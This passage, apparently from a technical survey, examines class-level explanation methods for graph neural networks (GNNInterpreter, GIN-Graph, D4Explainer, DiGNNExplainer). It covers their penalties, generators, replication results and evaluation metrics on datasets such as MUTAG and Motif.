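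The randomness now enters only through $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on $\omega$, so we can differentiate $\tilde a$ with respect to $\omega$. The value of $\tilde a$ exceeds one half exactly when $\epsilon > 1-\theta$, which happens with probability $\theta$, just as for the original coin.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $\tilde a$ comes to 0 or 1. Suppose $\theta = 0.8$, so that $\omega \approx 1.39$. At Wang and Shen's setting of $\tau = 0.2$, a draw of $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives $\tilde a \approx 0.999$ and a draw of $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives 0.017. At $\tau = 1$, the second draw would give 0.31. The training graphs contain no partial edges, so a low temperature keeps the network's inputs closer to real graphs. The explained network also needs a small modification so that it passes messages between every pair of nodes and weights each message by the strength of the edge.

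A drawback of the low temperature is that changing $\omega$ barely affects edges that are almost certain. The derivative of $\tilde a$ with respect to $\omega$ is $\tilde a(1-\tilde a)/\tau$, which is 1.25 when $\tilde a = 0.5$ but only about 0.005 when $\tilde a = 0.999$. To counter this, GNNInterpreter penalises large values of $\omega$, using both their absolute values and their squares.

Without a size limit, the search could keep adding copies of whatever raises the score. A budget penalty discourages this:

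$$R_b = \text{softplus}\Big(\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij} - B\Big)^2, \qquad \text{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$$

The sum is the expected number of edges and $B$ is the budget. With $B = 20$, the penalty is almost zero at 10 expected edges, 0.48 at 20 and 100 at 30. The last penalty, meant to keep the graph connected, adds up the KL divergences between the probabilities of edges that share a node, so it is lower when neighbouring edges have similar probabilities. The divergence between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is about 1.76 nats. If all edges have the same probability, the penalty is zero even when the graph is nearly empty or nearly complete, so it doesn't guarantee a sensible shape.

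Each round of the search draws ten relaxed graphs, averages their objective values, subtracts the penalties, and updates the parameters by gradient ascent. After convergence, the program samples from Bernoulli distributions with the learned probabilities to produce explanation graphs.

Wang and Shen describe the result as a generative distribution, but it differs greatly from the tilted distributions of the previous section. If every probability except $\theta_{ij}$ is fixed, the expected objective is $\theta_{ij}$ times its average with the edge, plus $1-\theta_{ij}$ times its average without it. This is linear in $\theta_{ij}$, so moving the probability to 0 or 1, whichever end is higher, never lowers the objective. Repeating this for every edge and node gives a single graph, so without the penalties, some single graph is always at least as good as any distribution over graphs. GNNInterpreter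 is in effect a search for a maximum, and the penalties leave a little variation around it.

Because edges are sampled independently, the distribution also can't represent a choice between alternative structures. Suppose each graph in a class contains one of two triangles, and each of the six edges has probability one half. Only one draw in 32, on average, will contain one complete triangle and no edge of the other. Wang and Shen reply that the gradients pass through the network's message passing, so the learned probabilities depend on one another. That helps the search find a coherent graph, but the edges are still sampled independently once the probabilities are set.

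### Class probabilities and random seeds

Wang and Shen tested the method on MUTAG, Motif and two more synthetic datasets, Cyclicity and Shape. In Cyclicity, every edge is red or green. Graphs in the cyclic classes contain a cycle of one colour, while those in the Acyclic class have no cycle or one of mixed colours. Shape contains wheels, grids, stars, lollipops (a fully connected cluster with a tail) and a class of random graphs. For each class, they drew 1,000 explanation graphs from the learned probabilities and averaged the network's probability for the target class. They did the same for random graphs about the same size as those in the data.

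Those averages came from one trained version of the method per class. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, repeated the experiment with the public code and 100 random starting points (seeds) per class. They called a run good if its graphs' average probability was at least 0.9.

| Dataset | Class | Random graphs | Wang and Shen | Vasilcoiu and colleagues, average | Good runs |
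|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | Mutagen | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 100% |
| MUTAG | Nonmutagen | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 87% |
| Cyclicity | Red Cyclic | 0.023 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 84% |
| Cyclicity | Green Cyclic | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 22% |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 37% |
| Motif | House | 0.000 | 0.918 | 0.787 | 41% |
| Motif | House-X | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.276 | 11% |
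| Motif | Complete-4 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 6% |
| Motif | Complete-5 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.131 | 7% |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.214 | 0.742 | 0.222 | 0% |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.840 | 45% |
| Shape | Grid | 0.151 | 0.996 | 0.782 | 2% |
| Shape | Star | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Wang and Shen's near-perfect scores for Nonmutagen and Acyclic mean little, because random graphs score above 0.93 in those classes. In the other classes, the scores show only that the search can find graphs the network labels confidently. Das and Heindorf (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, point out that the evaluations of XGNN and GNNInterpreter relied on class scores and didn't compare even simple graph statistics.

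In the replication, the results depended heavily on the seed. Vasilcoiu and colleagues attribute this mainly to small graphs, where adding one edge can move the predicted probability from almost 1 to almost 0, for instance by creating a cycle in an acyclic graph. Smooth edges don't remove such a jump. The method did better on graphs of online discussions with hundreds of nodes, where a single edge matters less. For threads in which people question a few respondents, the explanations showed the expected pattern of a few users answering many others. For general discussion threads, the generated graphs looked almost random, and random graphs already got a probability of 0.99.

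The explanations also depend on tuning. Wang and Shen chose the penalty weights for each class by grid search, and the published budget weights range from 1 for Lollipop to 10,000 for Complete-5. With the published weights, Vasilcoiu and colleagues got empty graphs on Motif. Wang and Shen describe raising the budget weight gradually over the first 500 steps, but they don't mention that the public code lowers the weight while the class probability is below 0.9 and raises it afterwards, or that the search can stop early once the probability reaches 0.9. One version of the code produced Motif explanations with 80 to 100 nodes, and another produced about 20. Since someone has to choose these settings, the method still needs some of the domain knowledge it was meant to make unnecessary.

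Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) had similar trouble with GNNInterpreter in *GIN-Graph*. They tried 1,000 combinations of settings and allowed it twice the training time of their own method, but got no valid explanations for House, House-X, Complete-4, Green Cyclic or Acyclic. They cite the loss of the original datasets and a lack of guidance on settings. Because they were testing a competitor to their own method, the independent replication is stronger evidence, though the two studies agree on most of these classes.

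### Two tests beyond the class score

Wang and Shen also tested whether the explanations reveal what the network responds to. The network gave their House-X explanation a probability of 1, even though the explanation did not match the House-X shape. They looked for what the explanation and the true shape had in common, and guessed that the network's prediction depends on how many differently coloured neighbours certain nodes have. They then drew eight wrong shapes that satisfy this rule and attached each to the same 5,000 base graphs.

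For each wrong shape, the network labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the graphs as House-X, about 66% on average. It correctly labelled the rest as Others. It labelled 4,990 of the graphs with the true shape as House-X. This is good evidence that the explanation had exposed a real flaw, because Wang and Shen derived the rule first and the network then made the predicted mistakes. They didn't test wrong shapes that break the rule, but the network was nearly perfect on ordinary test graphs from the Others class, so it doesn't call every unfamiliar shape House-X.

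A similar test for Complete-4 was mostly successful. For six of seven wrong shapes, the network misclassified about 60% of the graphs, but for the seventh it misclassified only two of 5,000, so the proposed rule was incomplete. Vasilcoiu and colleagues couldn't repeat the House-X test. Their explanations with a probability of 1 were much larger than the originals, and the team couldn't extract a rule from them.

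Without such a test, a strange explanation is ambiguous. Wang and Shen trained another network to decide whether edge colours agree with the colours of the nodes they join. The explanation for the "consistent" class contained inconsistent colours, although the network was 99.6% accurate on test data. They took this as a warning that the network may misclassify graphs with a few wrong edges. It could equally mean that the search for an explanation had left the region where the network is reliable.

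Wang and Shen also tested the prior itself by removing the similarity term while explaining the mutagen class. They displayed two graphs made with the term and two made without it. The graphs made without it had significantly higher logits but contained no NO₂ groups, even though this network treats NO₂ as evidence of mutagenicity.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues found instead that $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 10$ gave the same graph with the same logit for 19 of 20 seeds. For the remaining seed, the logit was positive with the term and negative without it. The term may have shifted the edge probabilities slightly without changing the final graph, but it evidently had little influence. Twenty runs are better evidence than two illustrated pairs, but the comparison isn't exact because the code differed from the published description, and the MUTAG classifier supplied with it had a test accuracy of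 83%, not the published 95%.

### Why the class mean constrains so little

One weakness of the similarity term, in any implementation, is that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length. The embeddings $(3,1)$ and $(30,10)$ point the same way, so they have the same similarity to any class mean, but a linear logit with no constant term would be ten times as large for the second. The search can therefore produce embeddings far longer than those of any real graph, as long as they point in the right direction.

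The cosine term is also bounded, while the logit isn't. Going from a perfect match to the exact opposite lowers the term by $2\lambda$, or 20 at the MUTAG setting, whereas a Gaussian penalty keeps growing with distance. An ordinary departure, such as a fall in the cosine from 0.95 to 0.90, lowers the term by only 0.5 when $\lambda = 10$ and 0.05 when $\lambda = 1$, so a slightly higher logit makes up for it.

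The term is weak when read as a prior, which is how Zhou and colleagues read penalties in general. It implies a density over embeddings proportional to $e^{\lambda\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between an embedding and the class mean. If every direction were equally available in the MUTAG classifier's 64-dimensional embedding space, draws from this density would have an average cosine of only about 0.15 at $\lambda = 10$ and about 0.016 at $\lambda = 1$. Real embeddings occupy a narrower range of directions, so their cosines are higher, but much of that similarity arises because activation functions such as the ReLU make embedding values mostly positive, and even unrelated vectors of positive numbers point in broadly similar directions. If each value is the absolute value of an independent standard normal variable, the typical cosine between two such vectors is about 0.64.

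Averaging loses more information. Suppose half the graphs in a class have embeddings near $(4,0)$ and half near $(0,4)$. The mean is $(2,2)$, and real members have a cosine of only 0.71 with it. A graph at $(2,2)$ has a cosine of 1, so the prior scores it above every real example. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* argues more generally that no single prototype can summarise a network's decision for a class. *GnnXemplar* (2025) instead measures distances to several chosen examples in embedding space, though it explains node classification rather than graph classification.

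Nian, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching*, deal with length by minimising a squared distance:

$$\left\lVert\, \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{G\in D_c} h(G) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{S\in S_c} h(S) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $D_c$ contains the training graphs of the class and $S_c$ is a small set of explanation graphs. The method adds up this distance over versions of the network saved at different stages of training. An explanation at $(30,10)$ is now far from a mean at $(3,1)$. The set can also cover both groups in the example, since graphs at $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ average to $(2,2)$. But two identical graphs at $(2,2)$ have the same average, so the method doesn't require the set to cover both groups.

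Nian and colleagues also tried training new networks on the explanation graphs alone. On MUTAG, networks trained on graphs from XGNN or GNNInterpreter soon diverged from the original network's predictions, while networks trained on graphs from Nian and colleagues' method stayed close. The test favours methods built to reproduce training, including theirs, but it suggests that graphs chosen for a high class score leave out much of what the network learned from the data.

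Even an exact match of embeddings doesn't guarantee a plausible graph. A message-passing network that ignores bond types gives the same node vectors to a ring of six carbon atoms and to two separate triangles of carbon, because every atom in both graphs is a carbon with two carbon neighbours. With mean pooling, the graph embeddings are also identical. The logit and the cosine come from the same network, so each has the same value for both graphs. Mean pooling also gives five separate copies of a fragment the same embedding as one copy, so only the budget penalty can limit the number of copies.

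### Counterexamples and a degree check

Yue and colleagues illustrate the problem using two graphs from a network trained on MUTAG. One graph has edges between almost all pairs of nodes, and the other is close to a single long path. The network gives both a probability of almost 100% for Nonmutagen, and their cosine similarities exceed 0.9. The probabilities are not very surprising if this network, like Wang and Shen's, treats Nonmutagen as its default class. The cosine similarities are more informative because they show that two obviously wrong structures can satisfy the term meant to exclude them.

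On Motif, keeping an explanation close to the class mean can even make it worse. When Yue and colleagues removed the planted shapes, the network's accuracy on the four shape classes fell from at least 99.1% to at most 0.17%, so the shapes provide nearly all the evidence. But in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the shapes alone lay outside the clusters of whole graphs. Such plots can distort distances, but mean pooling would produce the same effect. A planted house makes up five of a typical graph's 57 nodes, so it contributes only about 9% of the average. The rest comes from background nodes, which are unrelated to the class. The similarity term therefore makes the search favour an embedding dominated by background.

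One of Vasilcoiu and colleagues' runs returned the exact House-X shape, and the network gave it a probability of only 0.62. The shape determines the label in every training graph, but it always appears there with a background, so the explanation a reader would most like to see may itself be out-of-distribution.

GNNInterpreter's budget penalty can discourage nearly complete graphs, but a path has few edges and so incurs little penalty. Yue and colleagues add a check on the number of edges per node, $x = e/n$, which they call the average degree (the usual definition is twice as large). They reject an explanation if its $x$ is more than three standard deviations from the class mean. For Nonmutagen, the mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so the accepted range is 0.988 to 1.252.

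A path of ten nodes has nine edges, so $x = 0.9$ and

$$\frac{0.9 - 1.12}{0.044} = -5.0$$

The path is five deviations below the mean and fails the check. A complete graph of ten nodes has 45 edges and is about 77 deviations above the mean. Yue and colleagues widened the range to five deviations when they compared their method, which generates graphs with a learned model, against GNNInterpreter. A path of eleven nodes passes this looser check.

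They also combine the measures into a validation score,

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}, \qquad d = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $p$ is the class probability, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the class mean and standard deviation of $x$. Multiplying the three means that a graph can't make up for a very poor value on one of them. For the ten-node path, $d = e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. With $s = 0.9$ and $p = 1$, the score is 0.015. The valid explanation that Yue and colleagues show alongside the two bad graphs scores 0.63.

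The score is more useful for automatically rejecting bad candidates, which Wang and Shen's two criteria can't do, than for ranking good ones. Two of its three factors are quantities that GNNInterpreter already maximises, so they add little independent evidence. The third is highest for average graphs, so a real molecule one standard deviation from the mean gets $d = 0.61$, while a generated graph with exactly the average ratio gets 1.

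The degree check also rejects some sensible explanations. A connected graph without cycles has one fewer edge than it has nodes, so with these figures every such graph with fewer than 84 nodes fails. An isolated NO₂ group has three atoms and two bonds, so its edge-to-node ratio is 0.67, ten standard deviations below the Nonmutagen mean.

A good ratio of edges to nodes also doesn't guarantee a possible molecule. For example, a graph of one carbon atom with nine neighbours, plus two edges among the outer atoms, has 11 edges on 10 nodes. Its ratio is 1.1, and it gets $d = 0.90$. But the central atom has more than twice as many neighbours as carbon allows, so XGNN's valency rule would have rejected the graph.

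## Class-level graph explanations from learned generators

A class average is a single vector, so it can't record which combinations of nodes and edges occur in real graphs. A generator is a model trained on real graphs until its random output resembles them, so it can record much more. An explanation method can then steer that output towards a class. Yue and colleagues built GIN-Graph, the method behind the degree check, on a generative adversarial network (GAN). D4Explainer and DiGNNExplainer instead use diffusion models, which turn random graphs into realistic ones step by step.

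### A generator trained against a critic

GIN-Graph trains two networks together. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an adjacency matrix and a node feature matrix. The critic $D$ assigns a number to any graph, and training raises that number for real graphs and lowers it for generated ones. The generator tries to get a high number from the critic and a high class probability from the explained network, whose weights stay fixed. It minimises

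$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_c(G(z)) - \lambda\, D(G(z))\big]$$

Yue and colleagues weight the class term instead, so their weight corresponds to $1/\lambda$ here. They use the Gumbel-Softmax, a version of the Concrete distribution for more than two categories, to pass gradients through the choice of edges and atom types.

The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] + \alpha\big(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert - 1\big)^2$$

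where $x$ is a real graph and $\hat x$ is a random point between a real graph and a generated one. The last term keeps the critic's slope close to 1. Among all functions with a slope of at most 1, the largest possible gap between the average value on real graphs and on generated graphs is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

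With a perfect critic and an unlimited generator, the compromise moves each real graph $x$ to the graph $y$ that maximises $\log p_c(y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)$, where the second term is the penalty for distance. Raising the class probability from 0.01 to 0.99 increases the first term by $\log 99$, or about 4.6. An undirected edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix, so changing $k$ edges moves the graph by $\sqrt{2k}$. At $\lambda = 1$, the increase exceeds the penalty for up to ten changed edges.

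Exponential tilting can never produce a graph that has zero probability under the prior. Here, the penalty for a graph that never occurs in the data is only its distance from the nearest real one, so the generator can reach evidence that is missing from the data. It can also stop at an impossible molecule that is a few edges away from a real one.

The actual critic is a message-passing network, so it can fail to tell a six-carbon ring from two triangles, just as the similarity term did. GANs also tend to produce little variety. *MolGAN* (2018), which trained a GAN for small molecules together with a reward for chemical properties, reports this as its main limitation. GIN-Graph combines similar goals, and Yue and colleagues report no measure of variety.

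### Pruning the training graphs

On Motif, a generator that imitates whole graphs will mostly produce background. Without correction, GIN-Graph's explanations had a dense cluster, corresponding to the planted shape, attached to a sparse remainder. Yue and colleagues therefore prune the Motif and Cyclicity graphs before training the generator. The pruning program repeatedly removes some nodes at random, runs the explained network on the rest, and keeps or reverses the deletion depending on the class probability. It stops after a set number of successes or failures.

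The published rule keeps a deletion if the class probability falls, which would soon destroy the planted shape. All the shapes survived, so the program presumably does the opposite. Even the most aggressive setting, which allowed 50 successful deletions and 50 failures, never reduced a graph to the bare shape. Yue and colleagues infer that the shape alone doesn't maximise the class probability. After pruning, the embeddings of the bare shapes lay closer to the clusters of training graphs, and GIN-Graph generated all four shapes.

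However, pruning changes what the prior means. The critic now compares explanations with fragments that the explained network's scores helped select, so the prior includes some of the class evidence. Pruning also did harm on MUTAG, where pruned molecules usually kept their NO₂ groups but could lose their carbon rings. A generator trained on such fragments would learn to produce unrealistic molecules. The MUTAG results below come from whole molecules.

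*Gen-GraphEx* (Saha, Das and Bandyopadhyay, 2025) also uses the explained network to choose the generator's training data. It fits a generator to the graphs that the network assigns to a class, which requires the network's predictions but no access to its hidden layers. *MAGE* (2024) uses larger building blocks. It finds the motifs that matter for a class of molecules and trains a generator to assemble them into explanations.

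### Validation scores

Yue and colleagues compared GIN-Graph with GNNInterpreter on the same networks, using their validation score, which combines embedding similarity, class probability and edges per node. The table shows the average score of the top 10 and top 100 explanations for each class.

| Dataset | Class | Top 10, GIN-Graph | Top 10, GNNInterpreter | Top 100, GIN-Graph | Top 100, GNNInterpreter |
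|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | Mutagen | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| MUTAG | Nonmutagen | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
| Shape | Grid | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.671 |
| Shape | Star | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| Motif | House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Motif | House-X | 0.934 | 0.090 | 0.675 | 0.009 |
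| Motif | Complete-4 | 0.914 | 0.150 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Motif | Complete-5 | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
| Cyclicity | Red Cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| Cyclicity | Green Cyclic | 0.007 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.004 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

GIN-Graph's advantage is largest on Motif, where it had the benefit of pruning. Elsewhere the two methods' best explanations are about equally good, and GIN-Graph leads mostly among the top 100 explanations, which suggests that it produces good candidates more reliably. However, the same researchers designed both GIN-Graph and the score. A generator trained to imitate real graphs will tend to get the number of edges per node right, and GNNInterpreter has no term for that.

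A high score is also little indication that an explanation contains the right evidence. The best mutagen explanations average 0.984, yet Yue and colleagues acknowledge that neither method showed that both NO₂ and NH₂ groups are evidence of mutagenicity. GIN-Graph did reproduce the carbon structure of the molecules.

Both methods fail on Green Cyclic and Acyclic. Yue and colleagues call GIN-Graph's explanations for these classes "acceptable", but their average scores are only 0.007 and 0.004. An unusual number of edges can't be the only reason, because a graph at the edge of the five-deviation range allowed in this comparison would still score 0.0155 if its similarity and class probability were perfect. Similarity, class probability or both must also have been low.

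### Learning to remove noise from edges

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, use a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Training starts by damaging real graphs. At noise step $i$, every pair of nodes has a probability $\beta_i$ of being flipped, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. An edge ends up changed after $t$ steps if it has flipped an odd number of times, which has probability

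$$\bar\beta_t = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2\beta_i)$$

If each possible edge has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, the chance that it differs from its original state is 18% after two steps and about 45% after ten. This chance approaches one half, where every edge is equally likely to be present or absent regardless of the original graph.

The denoiser is a network that takes a damaged graph and the noise level, and outputs the probability that each edge was in the original. Its architecture can detect structures, such as cycles, that ordinary message passing can miss. Chen and colleagues train it with cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it gives to the true state of each edge. They say they weight the loss towards heavily damaged graphs, but their printed weight, $1 - 2\bar\beta_t + 1/T$ for a process of $T$ steps, falls from about 1 to $1/T$ as the damage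 increases, which favours lightly damaged graphs instead.

Generation runs the process backwards from a random graph. Like GNNInterpreter, the denoiser samples edges independently, but it does so repeatedly, so the edges sampled at one step can affect the probabilities at the next. In a class where every graph contains one of two triangles, if the current graph has two edges of the first triangle and none of the second, the denoiser should favour the first triangle's missing edge at the next step. Over many steps, the process can settle on either triangle, which a single set of independent edge probabilities can't do.

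### Choosing the best of K candidates at each step

For class-level explanations, Chen and colleagues train the denoiser on real graphs alone, without reference to the explained network. (They add a second loss for counterfactuals.) The network affects only the sampling:

1. Start with a random graph of $N$ nodes in which each edge is present with probability one half.
2. Use the denoiser to draw $K$ candidates for the clean graph.
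3. Keep the candidate to which the explained network gives the highest class probability.
4. Add noise to it again, slightly less than before, and return to step 2 until no noise remains.

Sampling from the class distribution given by Bayes' rule would require weighting every possible clean graph by its class probability, but there are far too many to enumerate. Keeping the best of $K$ is a greedy substitute that needs only the network's outputs. *DiGress* (2022), a diffusion model for graphs with several node and edge types, instead steers generation with gradients. Gradients cannot pass through the sampling of discrete edges, as *ProtoGuide* (2026) explains, so *DiGress* treats the graph as continuous and linearly estimates how each change would affect the prediction. That estimate can be poor when edges matter in combination, as they do in a cycle.

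Chen and colleagues compared their explanations with XGNN's, averaging over 100 graphs. BA-3Motif contains random graphs joined to a house, a cycle or a grid. The Tree-Cycle task is to classify a node as part of the tree or part of one of the cycles attached to it. Mutag here is a set of 4,337 molecules, compared with 188 in MUTAG. Density is the number of edges divided by the square of the number of nodes.

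| Dataset | Nodes | D4Explainer, probability | D4Explainer, density | XGNN, probability | XGNN, density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BA-3Motif | 5 | 0.997 | 0.313 | 0.632 | 0.552 |
| BA-3Motif | 7 | 0.998 | 0.294 | 0.834 | 0.433 |
| Mutag | 6 | 0.832 | 0.278 | 0.523 | 0.537 |
| Mutag | 8 | 0.920 | 0.315 | 0.875 | 0.437 |
| Tree-Cycle | 5 | 0.991 | 0.400 | 0.968 | 0.400 |
| Tree-Cycle | 7 | 0.989 | 0.343 | 0.992 | 0.367 |

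D4Explainer usually gets the higher probability with fewer edges. Lower density isn't always an advantage, though Chen and colleagues treat it as one. XGNN's density of 0.552 would mean 13.8 edges on five nodes, where only ten are possible, so the measure evidently counts each edge twice. D4Explainer's 0.313 then corresponds to an average of 3.9 edges. A connected graph on five nodes needs at least four edges, a five-node cycle has five, and a house has six. The network therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to graphs that are, on average, too sparse to contain the shapes that define its classes.

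The size may be part of the problem. Mutag's molecules average 30 nodes, so a denoiser trained on them gets little training on graphs with six. Chen and colleagues concede that choosing $N$ may take domain knowledge, and suggest trying several values and keeping the one with the highest class probability. Doing so brings back some of the unconstrained search that the diffusion model was supposed to replace. Their sampling procedure also has no step that chooses node types. This is a serious omission for molecules, where the evidence depends on which atoms are nitrogen and oxygen.

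More steps and more candidates both tend to raise the class probability. For six-node Mutag explanations with $K = 20$, the average was 0.524 with 10 steps, 0.812 with 50 and 0.832 with 100. With 50 steps, it was 0.799 for $K = 10$ and 0.823 for $K = 30$. Each extra step adds both a round of selection and another chance to remove noise, and these two effects can't be separated without a run at $K = 1$.

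### Generating first and selecting afterwards

Das and Heindorf's method, DiGNNExplainer, uses the network being explained only after generating graphs. It handles graphs with several types of nodes and with real node features. One of their datasets, DBLP, is a citation network of 26,128 authors, papers, terms and conferences, and the task is to assign each author to one of four research areas. An author's features record which keywords appear in their papers. Another dataset, IMDB, links films to directors and actors, and the task is to classify the films.

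Each of these datasets is one large graph, so Das and Heindorf first sample small training graphs from it. Each sample starts at a random author and spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has exactly $n$ nodes. They collect 200 samples for each of six sizes and train a separate *DiGress* model on each size. A single model for all sizes was faster but gave worse explanations.

Other diffusion models generate the node features. For keywords, the noise changes one discrete value into another, so a keyword is always either present or absent. The node type that the network classifies has a separate feature model for each class. The candidates therefore contain features typical of each class, according to the dataset's labels, before the explained network scores them.

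Generating structure and features separately can link nodes whose features don't fit together. For example, a generated author node may have keywords that suit a database researcher but be linked to papers on unrelated subjects, because the model that generates papers doesn't take the author into account. Das and Heindorf tried to model this dependence, but left it out because it made the generated features less similar to real ones.

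The program then checks each graph against the dataset's schema, which lists the pairs of node types that an edge may join. Of 1,536 generated graphs, 231 remained for DBLP and 188 for IMDB, so the generator had evidently not learned this rule reliably. The schema serves the same purpose as valency in XGNN, but a program can read it from the data. Finally, for each class, DiGNNExplainer returns the remaining graph with the highest predicted probability.

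### When the strongest pattern is rare

Selecting from finished samples limits how far an explanation can stray from the generator. If we rank graphs by class score and let $u$ be the share of the generator's output that scores lower than a given graph, the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$ relative to an ordinary draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

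or less if there are ties. For IMDB's 188 candidates, this is about 4.2 nats. D4Explainer selects repeatedly, so its deviations can accumulate. With $K = 20$, each step can add up to 2.05 nats, and 50 steps could add as much as 102. The true figure is probably much lower, because the new noise erases part of each choice, but the method has far more room to leave the data.

The limit protects plausibility, but it can hide what the network responds to most strongly. Suppose a rare substructure raises the class probability more than anything else and appears in one of every 1,000 valid samples. The chance that at least one of 188 candidates contains it is

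$$1 - 0.999^{188} \approx 17\%$$

A 95% chance would take about 3,000 valid candidates. At IMDB's rejection rate, that means generating about 24,500 graphs, which would take over two hours at the reported speed. If the generator never produces the substructure, generating more graphs won't help.

Guided generation can do better because a candidate with part of the pattern can survive one step and gain the rest later. This works only if the partial pattern already raises the class probability. If the network responds only to a closed cycle, for example, a partial cycle won't raise that probability.

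The better approach depends on the purpose of the explanation. A user who wants to know what usually leads the network to predict a class may accept missing a rare trigger, but an auditor looking for hidden flaws would not. *GNNAnatomy* (2024) argues that maximising the class probability, even with a plausibility constraint, also introduces a bias, because it favours patterns the network has learned fully and misses those it has learned only in part. Showing several of the highest-scoring graphs, which DiGNNExplainer's code allows, would help only if the graphs differ from one another.

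### The cost of training a generator

On MUTAG, DiGNNExplainer took 6,910 seconds, compared with 658 for D4Explainer, 27 for XGNN and 5 for GNNInterpreter. On large graphs, DiGNNExplainer is faster than D4Explainer, the other diffusion method, because it trains only on small samples regardless of the original graph's size. On DBLP, it took 5,875 seconds and D4Explainer took 39,175.

Nearly all of the time on MUTAG, 6,699 seconds, went into training the graph generators. Selecting the explanations took less than a second. Since the generators don't depend on the explained network, one could reuse them for any network trained on the same data. GIN-Graph lacks this advantage because its generator's training uses the explained network's loss. GNNInterpreter's 5 seconds don't include tuning. Trying 1,000 settings, as Yue and colleagues did, would take about 5,000 seconds at that speed.

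### Two measures called faithfulness

Das and Heindorf evaluate explanations with two measures. Predictive faithfulness is the explained network's probability for the target class, averaged over the $C$ classes. Ground-truth faithfulness is the share of known motifs that the explanation contains:

$$\mathrm{PF} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i(G_i), \qquad \mathrm{GF} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}\mathbf{1}[M_{ij}\subseteq G_i]$$

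Here $G_i$ is the explanation for class $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of that class's $M_i$ motifs. Synthetic datasets come with known motifs. For real datasets, Das and Heindorf find motifs with the Louvain algorithm, which identifies groups of closely connected nodes in the data. Each table cell gives predictive faithfulness, then ground-truth faithfulness.

| Dataset | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | D4Explainer | DiGNNExplainer |
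|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DBLP | 0.243 / 0.549 | 0.561 / 0.729 | 0.306 / 0.418 | 0.999 / 0.882 |
| IMDB | 0.268 / 0.627 | 0.394 / 0.661 | 0.379 / 0.519 | 0.974 / 0.913 |
| MUTAG | 0.952 / 0.367 | 0.780 / 0.324 | 0.433 / 0.294 | 1.000 / 0.425 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.275 / 0.292 | 0.263 / 0.654 | 0.343 / 0.368 | 0.315 / 0.766 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.566 / 0.288 | 0.601 / 0.565 | 0.519 / 0.396 | 0.525 / 0.716 |
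| Tree-Grids | 0.521 / 0.608 | 0.520 / 0.667 | 0.510 / 0.760 | 0.507 / 0.893 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.333 / 0.296 | 0.485 / 0.453 | 0.666 / 0.213 | 0.432 / 0.639 |

The large predictive gaps on DBLP and IMDB are misleading because the methods explained different networks. The older methods can't handle real node features, so they explained simpler networks that took only node types as input. When DiGNNExplainer also explained simpler networks, its predictive score fell to 0.641 on DBLP and 0.410 on IMDB, only slightly above GNNInterpreter's. Its ground-truth scores, 0.800 and 0.850, were still clearly higher than GNNInterpreter's.

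DiGNNExplainer's predictive scores are weak on the synthetic datasets. A network that gave every graph the same probabilities would score $1/C$, which is 0.25 for the four classes of BA-Shapes, 0.333 for BA-3Motif and 0.5 for the other two. Most of DiGNNExplainer's scores on these datasets are not far above those values. Das and Heindorf attribute this to the explained network, which they say is heavily biased towards the class of ordinary background nodes. That can't explain the scores on BA-3Motif, which has no background class. Chen and colleagues also obtained probabilities above 0.99 on BA-3Motif and Tree-Cycle with networks they trained themselves, so confident explanations are possible on those two datasets.

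A class score isn't enough to judge an explanation. For one baseline, Das and Heindorf replaced their diffusion models with a variational autoencoder, which compresses graphs into short vectors and generates new ones by decoding random vectors. On IMDB, the baseline's explanations had a predictive faithfulness of 0.999, higher than DiGNNExplainer's, so anyone judging by class score alone would have preferred them. But their ground-truth faithfulness was only 0.360, and their film features had an average cosine similarity of 0.0 with real ones.

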